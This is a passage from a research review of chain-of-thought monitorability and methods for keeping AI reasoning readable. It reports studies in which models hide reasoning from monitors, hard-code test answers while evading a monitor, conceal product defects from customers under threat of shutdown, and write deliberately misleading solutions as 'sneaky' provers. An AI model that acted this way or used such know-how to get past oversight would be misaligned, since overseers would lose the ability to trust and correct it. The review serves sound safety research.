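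Narrowing, in which training makes a model's most common habit nearly universal, could also make the model harder to monitor. If a model mentions a hint in four out of ten answers that the hint has changed, narrowing would leave it mentioning almost none. A model that started at six out of ten would end up mentioning almost every hint, even though it had learned nothing about being open. This may be one reason the results depend so much on the training data.

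A policy moves away from the starting model when its entropy falls, so in these experiments monitorability often improved as the policy moved away.

The researchers also measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token as it writes. In the more monitorable checkpoints, both the reasoning and the answer drew more on the question, while the answer drew less on the reasoning. This is a warning sign because a model could score well on monitorability by discussing everything in the question, including the hint, while its answer depended very little on that reasoning.

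To test for this, Xiong and colleagues replaced the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints that scored well on g-mean squared usually passed this test. For the smaller model, the two measures agreed in mathematics but not consistently elsewhere, so its gains are less certain.

The effect of reasoning length depends on whether it is varied in use or in training. OpenAI found that letting its models reason for longer in use helped the monitor, but Xiong and colleagues found that raising the maximum length during training made monitoring harder. The smaller model's average score fell from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with a limit of 8,192, even though the longer limit made the model slightly better at its tasks. They suggest that a higher limit in training encourages diffuse, repetitive reasoning.

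Xiong and colleagues did not test a length penalty, which differs from a fixed limit. In *Reasoning under pressure* (2025), MacDermott, Wei and colleagues examined length penalties and KL regularisation in controlled settings.

### When a better fit to human text reduces monitorability

Monitorability can also fall because a model has become better at predicting what people write. The standard measure of prediction is perplexity:

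perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ)])

Here p(x₁) is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, and so on for all n tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which means that on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

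In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published the company's internal figures and proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Pachocki argues that most of the intelligence in current systems comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, and that other methods mainly put it to use.

Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. This is probably because people leave out steps when they write. A delivery note might read "17 boxes of 23 pens, 391 pens in total" without showing the multiplication. To predict "391", a model has to do the calculation within its layers. As it gets better at such predictions, it can do more reasoning without writing anything down.

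*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a follow-up by the pseudonymous researcher draganover, collects evidence for the same link. Base-model perplexity correlates strongly with how well the finished models work without written reasoning. draganover wants every leading company to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. The correlation alone doesn't prove that better prediction is the cause, because newer models are usually also trained with more reinforcement learning and sometimes have a different architecture.

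There are also doubts about perplexity as a measure. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) notes that OpenAI calculated its perplexity figures on code that the models had not trained on, so the better prediction they show may not apply equally to other writing. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that perplexity ignores everything that happens after pretraining. Scores from different model families are also hard to compare, because the families divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

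Even so, the timing is suggestive. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, followed by a large improvement from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. The two training runs in which reinforcement learning did no obvious harm date from the period of little change, so we cannot infer from them what would happen once the base models improved.

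### Control over the chain of thought

The more a model can reason without writing text, the more it can leave out of its chain of thought. Researchers also measure how well a model can control what it writes there. For example, they might ask it to solve a physics problem without using the word "energy" in its reasoning, then check whether it obeys. Low control is reassuring, because a model that can't follow a harmless instruction like this probably can't alter its reasoning to get past a monitor either.

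In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its reasoning models were bad at controlling their reasoning. Larger models had more control, while longer reasoning and more post-training (the stages after pretraining, including reinforcement learning) reduced it. The post-training result suggested that further reinforcement learning would make deliberate concealment harder. In November, however, Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase control.

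The two findings can both be true. "Can increase" does not mean that it always does, and the effect may depend on the tasks, the data or the size of the model. But developers can no longer assume that more reinforcement learning will keep control low. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, that model's control increased during training. The card compares three models on chains of thought of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens:

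| Model | Reasoning texts successfully controlled |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra's practical advantage is probably larger than the table shows, because short texts are easier to control and Astra usually needs fewer tokens for a task.

A model's control over its reasoning text does not show whether that text is readable, and in principle the model could use this control to write more clearly. Astra did not do this in OpenAI's tests, where prompts asking it to be easier to monitor had no apparent effect.

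Training a model on instruction-following data made it easier to monitor in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, but it might also teach the model to obey constraints on its reasoning, which could offset some of that benefit. The researchers did not measure the model's control over its reasoning, so the size of this side effect is unknown.

### GPT-6 Astra and recurrent depth

Recurrent depth relaxes the standard Transformer's limit on unwritten reasoning by sending a token through some layers several times before the model writes the next one. For example, if a network with 60 layers runs 20 of them three times, each token passes through 100 layers in sequence, and none of the computation in the extra 40 appears in the text.

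Recurrent depth weakens the architectural part of Korbak and colleagues' case for monitoring the chain of thought. It doesn't affect the other part, since a model with recurrent depth can still use English words in their ordinary senses. The risk is that the words will cover less of the reasoning, which is a different problem from words changing meaning, as they did in o3.

GPT-6 Astra reportedly has this design, and draganover cites it as an example of how architecture can add to the effect of better prediction. OpenAI measured the drop in Astra's monitorability using monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. The reasoning was less revealing than in earlier models, though in some tests it was as revealing as before. Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better than they had with earlier models.

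Part of the reason is that Astra writes fewer tokens. The system card also includes an estimate from the UK AI Security Institute that Astra, with no written reasoning, can solve math problems that take people up to about 30 minutes. The estimates for earlier GPT models were far lower. Astra's may be too high, because some of the test problems may have been in its training data.

How much of this is due to recurrent depth is disputed. OpenAI says Astra uses only a little of it and attributes the drop in monitorability mainly to a jump in general ability. That is plausible given the link with perplexity, but the drop was also larger than expected from earlier models. Training a version of Astra without the repeated layers would help separate the causes. Outsiders can't study the model's unwritten reasoning because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a mode with the chain of thought turned off.

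### Conditions that affect the outcome

Three conditions help explain these results: whether the behaviour needs written steps, whether a reward applies to the text of those steps, and whether anyone else has to understand that text.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues showed in 2025 that models are easier to monitor on tasks that need real multi-step computation. Xiong and colleagues found their models less monitorable on larger logic puzzles and harder science questions. The two results are compatible because the monitor in the second study was looking for the use of a hint. Copying a hinted answer takes no written steps, even when solving the puzzle would take many, and a model is most likely to copy when it can't solve the puzzle. Monitorability therefore depends on whether the monitored behaviour needs written steps, however hard the task is.

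Astra fits this pattern, since OpenAI found that it could sometimes evade monitors that read only its reasoning, but found no sign that it could hide reasoning that a task required it to write out. This protection weakens as models improve, because a newer model may be able to do a calculation within its layers that an earlier model had to write down.

OpenAI usually keeps the chain of thought out of its rewards, but it has disclosed that it accidentally graded it during some reinforcement learning. OpenAI investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research's reviewer found the evidence mostly convincing and wrote that it removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

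Some exposure to a reward may not make a model's reasoning visibly harder to monitor. But hiding the reasoning from the grader does not fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. The effect also depends on what the reward encourages. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) use a reward on the reasoning to make it more informative.

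Outcome-only training doesn't require anyone except the model itself to be able to use its chain of thought. The evidence suggests that this alone doesn't ruin monitorability. OpenAI's two large runs showed no decline, and the small models improved. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also has high transfer utility, a measure of how much a weaker model can learn from it.

Without another reader, there is one less source of correction. The picture-game speakers also began with good English, yet training on the listener's success soon reduced their messages to repeated words. One likely difference is that repeated words worked well in the picture game, whereas ordinary step-by-step language helps a model solve mathematics problems. If a model learns to solve them as well without that language, nothing in the reward will favor keeping it.

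## Training methods that keep reasoning text readable

Developers can encourage a model to keep writing in ordinary language by giving it readable text to imitate, or by making part of the reward depend on the text. Each method protects only the properties that the examples show or the reward measures, and several methods reduce accuracy.

### DeepSeek's readable examples and language reward

DeepSeek used both methods to build R1. It first trained the base model to imitate readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with the reward for keeping to one language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek next collected correct, readable answers from the resulting model and used them in a second round of imitation, along with other material such as writing and translation. The final round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

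| | AIME 2024 | Chinese mathematics olympiad | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 88.1% | 46.6% |
| After the readable examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 71.7% |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| After the second round of imitation | 78.1% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 83.3% |

After the first round of imitation, the model scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME. DeepSeek attributes this to the small number of examples, and the model had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Later stages closed the gap on AIME, but R1 finished nine points behind R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad. The stages also used different data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of readability on performance. R1 still mixed languages on Chinese mathematics problems despite the two methods.

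The language-consistency reward is a simple fraction:

reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language directly to the rest of the reward. The model trained with this reward performed slightly worse than the one trained without it, but the researchers kept it because people find single-language text easier to read.

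The language reward has the most effect on problems that the model can already solve. If 16 answers to an English question are all correct, their correctness rewards are identical and cancel out. Suppose half of those answers are entirely in English and half contain 5% Chinese words. Their language scores are 1 and 0.95, with an average of 0.975 and a standard deviation of 0.025. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which turns the scores into +1 and −1. The 5% difference in wording then counts as much as the difference between right and wrong in a group that is half right. When some answers are wrong, the same 5% has little effect.

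The formula's score depends only on which language each word belongs to, so it doesn't change when a word's meaning does. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout an English text leaves the score at 1. o3's phrase "vantage illusions parted illusions" also scores 1, as does "watchers", whether the word means people in the scenario or a hidden grader. But a clear Chinese sentence that borrows the English word "undefined" scores below 1.

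### Prover-verifier games

A different approach is to reward text that a weaker reader can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary by training a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics with a reward for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. A small KL penalty during training did not prevent this loss of legibility. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when they judged these solutions.

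The remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover's prompt assigns it either a helpful or a "sneaky" role. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates as likely to be correct, while the sneaky prover earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier rates the same way.

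In the version that worked best, the program takes a batch of solutions to one problem and calculates each solution's margin, which is its verifier score minus the batch's average. A solution at or below average gets a reward of −1. A solution above average gets its margin as a reward if it fits the prover's role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky), and the negative of its margin if it doesn't. Suppose the margins are 2, 1, −1 and −2, and only the first solution is correct. The helpful prover's rewards would be +2, −1, −1 and −1. For the same four solutions, the sneaky prover's would be −2, +1, −1 and −1.

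Each round trains a new verifier and then a new prover, both from their original weights. Only the verifier's training examples change between rounds, because they include solutions from earlier provers. A trick that worked in one round therefore tends to fail in the next. OpenAI's published examples use a math problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution gives 5 × 9 as 36. A later one has no arithmetic errors but calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 instead of 3 × 3.

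Kirchner and colleagues had 75 people judge solutions, allowing 45 seconds for each, and collected almost 16,000 judgments. As the rounds went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the prover was considerably better at mathematics than the original model, and its solutions were as easy to check.

The model trained for legibility was still worse at mathematics than the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026) report accuracies of 60% and 80%, respectively, in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. According to OpenAI, the legible model kept half of the improvement that training for correctness alone would have brought. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

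The evidence about misleading solutions is weaker. People became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds, which suggests that solutions that mislead a small model also mislead people. But this result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it.

The method is also sensitive to the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier was trained with roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computation. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. Another version of the reward also failed, with the two roles settling into different styles, so the verifier could probably tell them apart without checking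 any mathematics.

All of this work used easy problems with known answers. The game also uses one network for both roles, so the resulting model has been trained to write subtle, convincing errors on request.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check can make it less accurate. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by splitting the work between two models. The solver is trained only to get correct answers. The translator rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator is rewarded for convincing the verifier only if it keeps the solver's answer and that answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, convincing the verifier lowers its reward.

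| Model | Accuracy on grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |
| Solver with a separate translator | 56.9% |

This small rerun, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, reproduced the legibility tax in an extreme form, and the translator removed it. The setup may have caused some of the tax, because the ordinary prover had to write its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee didn't test the solutions on human readers. They report only that translation generally made the solutions shorter and better structured.

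They call the translator faithful because its final answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time. This is a much narrower standard than faithfulness to the solver's computation. A translator could replace the solver's confused derivation with a correct one and still count as faithful. That is fine for checking an answer, but not for monitoring how the solver reached it.

Other researchers have moved the checking from training to when the model is used. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes Self-Proving Models, a 2025 method in which a fixed, hand-written verifier queries the trained model about each answer. The method suits problems for which someone can write such a verifier.

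### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Bakker and Anwar reward a chain of thought for being informative about what the model does next. The objective is mutual information, which measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output, beyond what the question already reveals. For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for one pair is

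r = (1/L) × [log p − log m]

Here L is the number of tokens in the output, p is the output's probability after its own chain of thought, and m is its average probability after all the chains for that question.

For example, an output might have a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the other three chains. The average is 0.3, so the bracket is log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. If the output were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because a monitor would learn nothing new from the reasoning.

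The program adds a cap on the highest rewards in each group, so that the least informative chains drive the updates. It also adds a penalty for changes in which outputs follow a given chain of thought, which discourages private codes. For example, if the model used to pick up the red block after writing "pick up the red block", it is penalised for switching to the blue one after the same text. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model gets no feedback on how to evade one.

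The researchers tested the method on three models after other training had made their reasoning harder to monitor. The first was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model trained with a length penalty that shortened its reasoning. A language-model judge's score for this reasoning on science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The method recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics it recovered only 24%. Simply rewarding the model for writing more worked about as well here, so much of the recovery may come from longer text.

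The second model had learned to write programs that pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones, while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The third had learned from synthetic documents to hide product defects from customers. It had also learned from them that its owners would shut it down if a monitor caught it reasoning about hiding defects.

| | Coding model, before | Coding model, after | Customer-support model, before | Customer-support model, after |
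|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats or denials | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of these that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

On these averages, undetected cheats fell from about 85% to 17% of the coding model's programs, and undetected denials fell from 34% to 2% of the support model's replies about defective products. Rewarding length alone raised the share of cheats caught to only 3.9%. But the support model had denied defects in 0.7% of cases before it read the documents, so the method did not fully restore its honesty.

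Much of the improvement came from a change in the coding model's behaviour, as it mainly learned to write reasoning that already tended to lead to correct programs. The share of programs that passed the hidden tests rose from 11% to 49%. Without the penalty on changed outputs, the monitor caught more of the remaining cheats (54.5%), but it also flagged 20% of the honest programs, compared with 4% with the penalty.

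The method also helped with models that nobody had deliberately degraded. A monitor read part of the models' reasoning about harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and predicted whether the answer would be safe. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers) rose from 64% to 75%, although the reasoning became shorter.

### Informative does not mean readable

The mutual-information reward does not require the reasoning text to make sense to humans. If a model always wrote "apple" before answer A and "pear" before answer B, those single words could earn a high reward. The penalty on changed outputs would discourage such a new code, but it measures change from the model's own starting point. If the model already used "watchers" to mean its grader, as o3 did, the penalty would tend to preserve that meaning.

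Bakker and Anwar accept this limit. They distinguish reasoning that lacks the necessary information from reasoning that contains it in a form people can't understand, and their method targets only the first problem. Their compression test does measure legibility, using Emmons and colleagues' scale. However, a language model gave the scores, and the researchers combined legibility with coverage, so a higher total can come from fuller reasoning that is no easier to read.

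Removing answers that the model had copied into its reasoning hardly changed the results, which suggests that copying does not explain them. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) had earlier used the same reward during ordinary reinforcement learning, to prevent damage rather than repair it.

### Filtering and rewriting old reasoning

Developers often train new models on reasoning from older ones, which lets them first remove text that is hard to read. DeepSeek did this twice for R1. For the first set of examples, R1-Zero wrote several answers to each of thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones and used simple rules to discard repetitive or mixed-language text. For the second round of imitation, it also dropped reasoning with long paragraphs or blocks of code, leaving about 600,000 examples. *R3S* (2026) used a similar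 filter on a smaller scale, keeping only answers that were correct and in the target language before teaching a small model to reason in that language.

Filtering requires little more than discarding text, but it can skew the remaining data. Models mix languages more on hard questions, so a language filter will probably remove a larger share of hard examples than easy ones. Rules like DeepSeek's also check only the form of the text, so a familiar word used with a new meaning would stay in the next model's training data.

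Rewriting keeps the examples that a filter would throw away. DeepSeek's annotators turned some of R1-Zero's reasoning into natural conversation, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The instructions included translating the reasoning into the language of the question. This is the closest thing to a direct test of turning drifted text into plain language, but DeepSeek combined rewriting with filtering, so the scores after that stage don't show the effect of rewriting alone.

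Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, tested paraphrasing on reasoning that was already readable. Another Claude model paraphrased 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A base model trained on the paraphrases did about as well as one trained on the originals. Little of the benefit therefore came from the exact wording, which suggests that reasoning can be rewritten without reducing accuracy much.

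Rewriting while the model is still reasoning is harder. An exploratory attempt gave bad results, according to a comment on *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests using this kind of rewriting during training. If the rewriter can't understand the text, it will lose some of the content and the model will do worse, so training should favour language that the rewriter understands.

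Nobody appears to have published a test of a rewriter on text as strange as o3's. The rewriter would have to identify what "illusions" means in each use, which even Schoen's team could not define in a glossary. A wrong guess would produce clear English that misreports the reasoning.

### Does pressure on the text improve only its appearance?

The main objection to training on a chain of thought is that a model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while still behaving badly. The coding model did this after training under pressure from a monitor. It cheated in 86% of its programs, and the monitor caught almost none of the cheats. Bakker and Anwar chose that checkpoint because it hid its failures, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Kirchner and colleagues also warn that any such pressure could encourage a model to hide its intentions.

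One proposal, which Kim and Lee later used, is to leave the chain of thought alone and train a separate explanation. This removes the pressure on the chain of thought, but it can still drift away from readable text, and the explanation may not match the original reasoning.

Another reply is that the risk depends on what the reward can detect. DeepSeek's language reward gives an admission of cheating the same score as an innocent remark if both are in the right language, so the model has little reason to hide anything. A reward that penalizes harmful content does give the model a reason to hide it. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward avoided this problem by scoring only the final summary, but its harmlessness reward also covered the reasoning.

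Imitation can also improve only how the reasoning looks. DeepSeek used examples that made R1 more likely to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we", because users find such reasoning more engaging. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. Imitation doesn't guarantee tidier text either, since o3's worst repetitions seem to have come from its safety training.

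Bakker and Anwar offer the most direct evidence against the objection. Before their training, the coding model often described a general solution and then wrote a program that hard-coded the test answers. Afterwards, its reasoning more often described what the program did. Cutting the reasoning short also changed the outcome more than before, in both the coding and customer-support models. On the safety benchmarks, the stated plans matched the answers better after training, but cutting the reasoning short did not change the outcome more than before.

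Some kinds of training pressure can make reasoning more honest as well as more informative. It is unknown whether these gains would last through further training or hold up in a model that was trying to evade its monitor.

| Method | What it holds fixed | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Readable examples | The style in which reinforcement learning starts | How the style changes afterwards |
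| Language-consistency reward | The share of words in the target language | What the words mean |
| Prover-verifier game | Whether a small model can check the solution | How the prover found the answer |
| Separate translator | The solver's final answer | The solver's own text, and whether the explanation matches it |
| Mutual-information training | How well the reasoning predicts the output | Whether people can read it |
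| Filtering | Correct answers and surface format in the training examples | Changed meanings, and any later drift |
| Rewriting | The wording of the training examples | Whether the new wording is accurate, and any later drift |
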